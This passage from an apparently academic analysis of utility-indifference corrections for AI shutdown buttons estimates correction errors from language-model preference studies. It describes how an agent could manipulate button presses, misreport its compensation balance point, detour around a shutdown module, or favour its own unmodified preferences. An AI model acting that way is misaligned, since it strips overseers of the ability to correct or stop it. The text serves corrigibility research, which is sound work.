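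When a fitted utility scale predicts choices accurately, a large gap on it between carrying on and shutting down lets designers be fairly confident which the agent prefers, and therefore whether a correction should be positive or negative. Failures of transitivity matter for the size of the correction, because where strong transitivity fails, the same choice frequency can imply different utility differences for different pairs of options. Where random utility also fails, even a separate correction for every ranking the agent might draw would not cover all its choices.

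### Whether fitted utilities guide behaviour

All of this evidence comes from answers to questions about preferences. An indifference correction also assumes that the agent acts to increase the utility in question. Zhou and Ackerman tested this assumption by offering models their preferred outcomes as rewards.

Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then judged which of the two texts was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

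*Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that the researchers needed tasks on which effort made a visible difference. They first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but instructions to try harder didn't raise the scores.

| Comparison | Share of judgments won by the first | Clear effect in the expected direction, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility reward | 51.2% | 0 |
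| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% | 25 |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The 28 cases are the combinations of seven models and four tasks. The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with a small effect of preferred rewards but not with one close to the effect of simple encouragement. The models were clearly able to write better, but offering them outcomes they had ranked highly did not prompt them to do so.

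Rewards did matter in at least one case. When the prize was funding for something generally harmful, the text written for it won only 40.5% of judgments against a text written with no prize. Training to avoid harm could produce this effect even if the model has no general drive to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is more mixed. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared several ways of measuring a model's values and found that all correlated only weakly with the model's preferred actions. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest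 fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Preferences may therefore carry over to other choices better than to effort. Tampering with a shutdown button is a choice, so the writing experiments don't rule out that a model's preferences would influence it. The reward was also promised in one sentence about an imaginary sponsor, and a model may not have treated it as real.

If the fitted utilities don't guide the agent's actions, an error in a correction based on them gives it no reason to interfere with its shutdown button, but an exact correction doesn't prevent interference either. The agent might resist shutdown because it is following an instruction to finish its task or copying behaviour from its training data, and adding a number to a utility it doesn't act on wouldn't change that.

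It may be better to estimate utilities from the kind of decision that matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, asks a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then finds the losses for different outcomes that best explain the decision. This is useful for a correction because its expected utilities must use the agent's own probabilities, even when they are wrong.

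### Trade-offs that involve shutdown

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, studied choices closer to the ones a correction would have to balance. They gave eight models trade-offs in six categories: less computing hardware, restricted capabilities, shutdown, deletion, oversight and leisure time. They used logistic regression to test whether a model's choices changed with the intensity of the scenario. The relationship was statistically significant in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and category.

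Designers would need at least this relationship between stakes and choices. To measure how much an agent dislikes being shut down, they have to vary what it gains or loses by accepting shutdown until it accepts half the time. If its choices don't respond to the stakes, they can't find that point. Mikaelson and colleagues detected no response in 25 of the 48 combinations.

A flat response can have several causes. The model might accept shutdown whatever it would lose by doing so, and its choices would then limit the utility difference without fixing its size. It might have a preferential gap, like those Thornley hopes to create by training. It might be answering at random. Or the stakes might not have varied enough to change its choices. An agent that always accepts shutdown doesn't need a correction to stop it from resisting, though it might still need one to stop it from causing the shutdown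 button to be pressed. In the other cases, designers would have no measured utility difference to use in calculating the correction.

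## How large the correction error is likely to be, and whether it matters

When an agent's choices respond to the stakes, designers can measure utility differences and use them to calculate a correction, but it will be wrong for several reasons. None of the language-model studies measured a correction error, so the total below is a rough illustration, calculated by applying their results to the running example.

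### An error budget

In the running example, carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 3, so the ideal correction is 7. Manipulation costs 0.1 and changes the probability of a press by 0.4, which gives the tolerance of 0.25. The calculation also assumes the following:

- The agent's worst and best outcomes are 10 units apart, and one unit of utility equals one unit of log-odds.
- Designers estimate utilities from two-option choices, through a chain of intermediate options, and then average over the possible outcomes.
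- Results about money, lives and policies carry over to shutdown, as a share of the range from worst to best.
- The error is the same for every action.
- The separate errors are independent, so their squares add.

Sampling error is the easiest part to reduce. A chain of seven steps with 100 choices per step gave a standard error of about 0.6. Language model queries are cheap, so designers could collect 10,000 choices per step and reduce the standard error to about 0.06.

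The choice of link function matters little if every step in the chain is moderate. When the agent picks the better option between 65% and 80% of the time at each step, replacing the logistic curve with the normal one changes the total by at most 1.5%, or about 0.1 units. In the earlier comparison of the two curves, relying on a nearly certain choice produced a gap of 1.9 units.

Some error remains because no single scale fits all the agent's comparisons. This error includes cycles and anything else specific to one pair of options. A better link function would not remove it, since Chawla and colleagues found that no single ordering explained their models' choices under any increasing link function. Earlier, a shift of 0.6 in each comparison was enough to reproduce the 94% accuracy with which fitted utilities predict held-out choices. The 28 fits by Zhou and Ackerman ranged in accuracy from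 88.9% to 100%, which by the same reasoning corresponds to shifts from 1.2 down to zero.

Departures from expected utility add 0.5 to 0.7, if the 5–7% gap that Mazeika and colleagues found in their strongest models applies here. The example counts this gap once, for carrying on, because it treats shutting down as a single certain outcome. As noted earlier, the gap can overstate the departure.

The largest error comes from measuring utilities in one context and applying them in another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes with no task and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They set the utility of "no change" to zero and calculated exchange rates, the ratios of one outcome's utility to another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was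 2.47 times the lowest. Exchange rates in any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55.

These are ratios of utility differences, and so is the quantity that matters here, the correction relative to the disutility of manipulation. Trhlik and colleagues compared outcomes that concern the model itself, such as stopping its own shutdown, with sums of money. The typical factor was 1.41 for $1 million and 1.53 for $100 million. A factor of 1.41 would turn an ideal correction of 7 into 5.0 or 9.9, an error of 2.0 or 2.9. A factor of 1.53 could make the error as large as 3.7.

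Rewording the question mattered less. In a separate task, ranking countries, changing the context significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37% of tests, and paraphrasing did so in 10%. Changing the temperature did so in 5%, about what chance alone would produce. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between earlier and later rewards. Some models shifted by more than 20 percentage points between framings, while others barely moved. A shift from 50% to 70% is a change of 0.85 in log-odds.

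| Source of error | Range | Used in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.06–0.6 | 0.06 |
| Link function | 0.1–1.9 | 0.1 |
| Comparisons that fit no single scale | 0–1.2 | 0.6 |
| Departure from expected utility | 0.5–0.7 | 0.6 |
| Change of context | 2.0–3.7 | 0 or 2.0 |

Adding the squares gives a typical error of 0.86 if designers measure the utilities in the context where the agent will act, and 2.2 if they do not. These are about three and nine times the tolerance of 0.25. If the total error is normal with those standard deviations, it falls within the tolerance 23% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second. Collecting more data would hardly help. To reduce the typical error to 0.25, even without a change of context, designers would have to cut both of the 0.6 entries to about 0.16.

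The budget leaves out mistakes about what the agent believes. Yamin and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to their models' stated probabilities, and the losses they inferred from the models' decisions changed little. A correction is more sensitive to such mistakes because it multiplies probabilities by utilities. If the utilities of success and failure differ by 10 units, an error of 0.05 in the probability the agent assigns to success changes the correction by 0.5 units.

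### The argument that partial coherence is enough

An error of this size matters if the incentive it creates exceeds what the agent loses by manipulating. The incentive is the error multiplied by the change in the probability of a press, so an error of 0.86 gives the agent at most 0.4 × 0.86 = 0.34 units for manipulating. That is only 3.4% of the distance between its worst and best outcomes, but it is more than the 0.1 units the agent loses by manipulating in the example.

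Defenders of the correction can answer that 0.1 is arbitrary and that the real penalty for manipulation is high, because manipulation takes effort, may fail, and would be disliked for its own sake by an agent that cares about people's wishes. A penalty of 0.34 would offset the smaller error and a penalty of 0.88 the larger one. But nothing guarantees a penalty that large, or any at all. Holtman's simulated agent tampered with its button as soon as tampering raised production by 1%.

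A further premise is that a noisy agent only slightly favours a slightly better action. Under the logistic rule, with manipulation costing χ,

P(manipulate) = 1 / (1 + e^(χ − 0.4|e|)).

The table applies this to a choice between normal work and whichever kind of manipulation the error favours.

| Correction error | Cost 0.1 | Cost 1 | Cost 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 27% | 1.0% |
| 0.86 | 56% | 34% | 1.4% |
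| 2.2 | 69% | 47% | 2.4% |

At the lowest cost, an error of 0.86 raises the rate of manipulation by only eight percentage points, so the premise is correct. But the agent manipulates 48% of the time even when the correction is exact. The noise that makes the agent insensitive to a small error also makes it insensitive to a small cost, so only a large cost keeps it from manipulating.

The error would matter more if choices were less noisy. With a tenth of the noise, an agent with an exact correction would manipulate 27% of the time if manipulating lowered its utility by 0.1, and an error of 0.86 would raise that to 92%. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively, so any protection from noise may weaken as models grow.

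The writing experiments by Zhou and Ackerman also suggest that errors in fitted utilities may have little influence on behaviour. If so, an exact correction would also have little effect, as discussed in the previous section.

### The argument that it is not enough

The opposing argument starts from the budget's assumption that the error is the same for all actions. A real correction would be too large for some actions and too small for others, so an agent that considers many actions will tend to pick one whose value the correction overstates. Suppose the errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.86, the actions are otherwise equally good, and each has a press probability of 0.5. The most overvalued action is then overvalued on average by 0.66 among ten actions, 1.4 among a thousand, and 2.1 among a million.

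Search also favours manipulation that causes a press over manipulation that prevents one, because causing a press adds the whole error to an action's value, while preventing one can only bring the error term to zero. The largest of a thousand errors is about 2.8, so raising the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 would add another 1.1 to the action's value. An agent that searches widely will therefore look for situations in which the correction overcompensates it for being shut down.

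The best objection to this argument is that the errors are not independent. Two ways of drafting the same email presumably share nearly all of their error, so a million actions may contain only a few dozen distinct errors. The largest error also grows slowly with the number of distinct errors. This weakens the argument but does not defeat it. If only a tenth of the error variance is specific to each action, the most overvalued of a thousand actions is still overvalued by 0.44, more than four times the penalty for manipulation in the example.

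The utility an agent gives up to influence its programmers may also fall as it becomes more capable. An agent that understands them well can persuade them with one well-chosen sentence, and the tolerable error shrinks in proportion to the utility given up. Designers can respond by building a loss for such influence into the agent's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does this by giving deference to people, access to the switch, truthfulness and caution much larger weights than the task. Its Theorem 2 covers a single decision in which the agent has learned these values imperfectly. The probability that the agent lies, acts without caution or fails to defer is at most a constant times the error in its learning and planning, and the constant falls as the gaps between the weights widen. A small error therefore causes at most a small rate of failure, whereas exact indifference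 has no such margin. But the guarantee requires the error to stay small as the weights grow, and multiplying a learned value by a large weight also multiplies its error.

Even if an agent rarely manipulates, it is likely to do so at least once over many decisions. If manipulating lowers its utility by 4.6, an agent with an exact correction manipulates in 1% of decisions, which gives a 63% chance of at least one manipulation in 100 decisions. The chance rises to 76% with an error of 0.86 and 91% with an error of 2.2. Repetition can also help designers detect and correct a persistent error, because the error produces a pattern. However, they can learn only from attempts they notice, and can correct the error only if no attempt permanently disables the button.

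Finally, the agent's preferences may become more coherent after the designers have set the correction. For the cyclic agent from the earlier section, the candidate corrections were −0.4, 2.0 and a fitted compromise of 0.4. If designers apply 0.4 and the agent later settles on preferences that require one of the other two, the error becomes 0.8 or 1.6, with no noise to reduce its effect. The error is larger for the agent that draws pro-work and pro-shutdown functions, since the average correction is wrong by 3 if the agent settles on either function.

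In the original proposal, the agent recalculates the correction from its current utilities, so the correction would change with them. Designers who estimate utilities from outside would have to measure them again. A more coherent agent would be easier to measure but might be less willing to cooperate. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models assign lower utility to futures in which their own preferences have been reversed, but they add that this does not show models actively resisting such changes.

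Which argument is stronger depends on how much the agent loses by manipulating. When it loses several units, an error of 0.86 makes little difference. When it loses almost nothing, a noisy agent will manipulate often even under an exact correction, and a decisive one will act on almost any error it can find. Current models are noisy enough that increasing the loss from manipulation would be a better use of effort than reducing the correction error. For a decisive agent that searches widely, the argument that partial coherence is not enough seems stronger.

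### Asking the agent for the correction

Designers could avoid most of the budget by measuring the correction directly. They would describe a situation and let the agent choose between nobody pressing the button and somebody pressing it while the agent receives compensation, such as extra output on its task. They would raise the compensation until the agent picks each option half the time, and that amount is the correction for that situation.

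Mazeika and colleagues used a similar procedure to study patience. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to estimate the later amount that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. They left out models whose choices produced no consistent curve.

The method needs no utility function for the rest of the world. In a Fechnerian model, an even split between two options means their utilities are equal, whatever the link function. Cycles among other options are irrelevant, and because the agent judges each prospect as a whole, nobody has to average the utilities of its outcomes. If the log-odds rise by one for each unit of compensation, about 250 choices near the balance point locate it to within 0.25 units with 95% confidence.

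It does require a single balance point. Suppose an agent accepts the press 30%, 55%, 45%, 60% and 80% of the time as compensation rises from 5 to 9. Its acceptance rate crosses 50% three times, at about 5.8, 6.5 and 7.3, and the gap between the first and last crossings is six times the tolerance. In the experiment by Ajayi and colleagues, about 40% of sequences contained at least one reversal like the drop from 55% to 45%. A sequence without reversals may also have no balance point, because the model may pick the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best consistency score, but its choices showed a statistically significant trend in only 58% of sequences.

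An agent that draws one of two opposed utility functions for each choice splits its choices evenly at every compensation between −2 and +4, but no value in that range makes it indifferent on any one draw. The method also assumes that an agent indifferent between a press and no press is indifferent between either one and any gamble over the two. This assumption is weaker than the full independence axiom.

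A larger drawback is that the answer holds only for the situation described. Covering the million histories in the earlier three-step example would take 250 million choices, compared with the 1.2 million that Trhlik and colleagues collected for their whole study. Designers could measure some situations and interpolate between them, but they would have to assume that utilities vary smoothly across situations, which reintroduces much of the coherence assumption the method was meant to avoid.

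The agent must also answer sincerely. If its true balance point is 7 and it acts as though it were 9, it receives 2 extra units after every press. With a press probability of 0.5, its expected gain is 1 unit, and it also has a reason to cause a press. Economists usually deal with this by drawing the compensation at random and carrying out whatever the person chose at that level, so a false answer can only hurt the person who gives it. This remedy fails for an AI agent that realizes the designers will also use its answers to set later corrections.

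### Planning as if nobody will press the button

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another method, "effective disbelief", that makes an agent behave as if some event Z could never happen. The agent keeps accurate beliefs about Z, but its reward is a constant, c, whenever Z occurs:

R′ = c if Z happens

R′ = R if it does not.

They compare it to betting on a coin. If an agent's reward is the same whatever it does when the coin lands heads, it will bet on tails at any odds, just as an agent certain of tails would.

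The method works only if Z is "unriggable", meaning that nothing the agent does can change its probability. The expected reward of a policy is then

P(Z) × c + P(not Z) × (expected R if Z does not happen).

The first term and the factor P(not Z) are the same for every policy, so the agent ranks policies by expected R without Z, regardless of c. If P(Z) is 0.5, an action worth 10 without Z beats one worth 9.9 by 0.05, whether c is 3 or −1,000. Designers therefore have no utility difference to estimate, and there is no correction error.

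In the concert example, Z is the event that no human checks a guest's ID, which happens at random 99% of the time. The robot receives a reward only in the other 1% of cases, so it behaves as if a human will check every guest, and gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are adults.

An agent can rig a shutdown button that people press for their own reasons, because it can talk to them. If Z is an ordinary press, c becomes the fixed shutdown payoff from the start of the running example, which had to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. Designers could instead change how the agent plans, so that it chooses its first action to maximize expected U_N given no press. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, note that an agent with an exact correction already plans this way. Building the rule into the agent's planning would make the numerical correction unnecessary, although the agent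 would still have an incentive to manage the news.

This rule suits partly coherent agents better than a correction does, because it needs only a ranking of actions. The agent that draws a pro-work or a pro-shutdown function would need no common correction, because neither function's value for shutting down affects the agent's plans. Context also does less damage, since the rankings of outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96 across the five contexts that Trhlik and colleagues tested, even though the exchange rates differed so much.

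A high overall correlation can hide important reversals. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Effective disbelief still requires a best action, which an agent with a cycle among its leading options does not have. It also requires the independence axiom, because the argument cancels the shared chance of receiving c from every option. Allais's ticket example shows how independence can fail. In this example, Z is the event that someone draws one of tickets 35–100, and c is what those tickets pay. Many people choose differently when c is $2,400 than when it is nothing, and an agent like them would not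 ignore what happens under Z. Designers can test for this without measuring utility by varying c and checking whether the agent's ranking of actions changes.

An agent that ignores the possibility of a button press will not prepare for one. For agents with a correction, Carey and Everitt prove that good shutdown behaviour follows only under several further conditions: people must still ask for a shutdown whenever they need one, the agent must still be able to obey whatever it did earlier, and shutting down must do no net harm. They contrast this with Jessica Taylor's proposal, "causal indifference", in which the agent plans for both a shutdown instruction and its absence as if it could not influence which occurs. Such an agent avoids building machines that ignore the button. The designers have to weigh U_N against U_S again, but no exact balance is needed, because Carey and Everitt's theorem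 only requires the penalty for disobeying to be large enough.

### Carey's shutdown game

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game that tests both ways of avoiding a calculated correction. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system treats a person's instructions as evidence about what that person wants. Carey supposes a 10% chance that the system's reward function has a sign error. In half of those cases, the system ignores its orders and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The person can gain at most 2, so the game is not worth playing.

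Hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown order makes the game worth playing. The person orders a safe action worth 1, and orders a shutdown if the system does something else. This earns 1 if the system works and 0 if it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

Carey then adds a detour that lets the system avoid the only place where a shutdown order takes effect, along with a simple version of utility indifference. Under this version, a system that shuts down receives the utility it would have expected from continuing after it reached that place. If the detour lowers the system's utility by a trivial amount, the faulty system goes to the button and accepts shutdown, and the person can again earn 0.9. If the detour raises its utility by a trivial amount, perhaps because it can reuse the button's parts, the system takes the detour and the game has a negative expected value again. Carey calls this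 version of indifference "brittle" and sees no reason to expect the detour to lower the system's utility rather than raise it.

Asking the system for its balance point and raising the compensation until the system favours neither route could remove the gain. But Carey notes that an exactly indifferent system's behaviour is often undefined. If a faulty system took the detour half the time, the expected loss would be 1.25, still more than the 0.9. Letting the person decide whenever the system is indifferent does not solve this, because the system would be indifferent wherever it could shut down and would have to ask for instructions every time.

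Planning as if no shutdown order will come does no better. If a detour yields slightly more even when nobody gives the order, the system still takes it. The detour changes the chance of a shutdown, so Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem does not apply.

A perfectly coherent agent would fail in both of these ways too, so imprecise utilities are not the cause. Carey concludes that a system needs a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, no incentive to remove it, and some small incentive to keep it, all of which should survive large mistakes elsewhere in the system. For a noisy agent, a small incentive would not be enough. With the larger error from the budget, the agent would manipulate in no more than 1% of decisions only if manipulating had a utility at least 4.6 + 0.4 × 2.2 = 5.5 units lower than not manipulating, which is more than half the distance between its worst and best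 outcomes.
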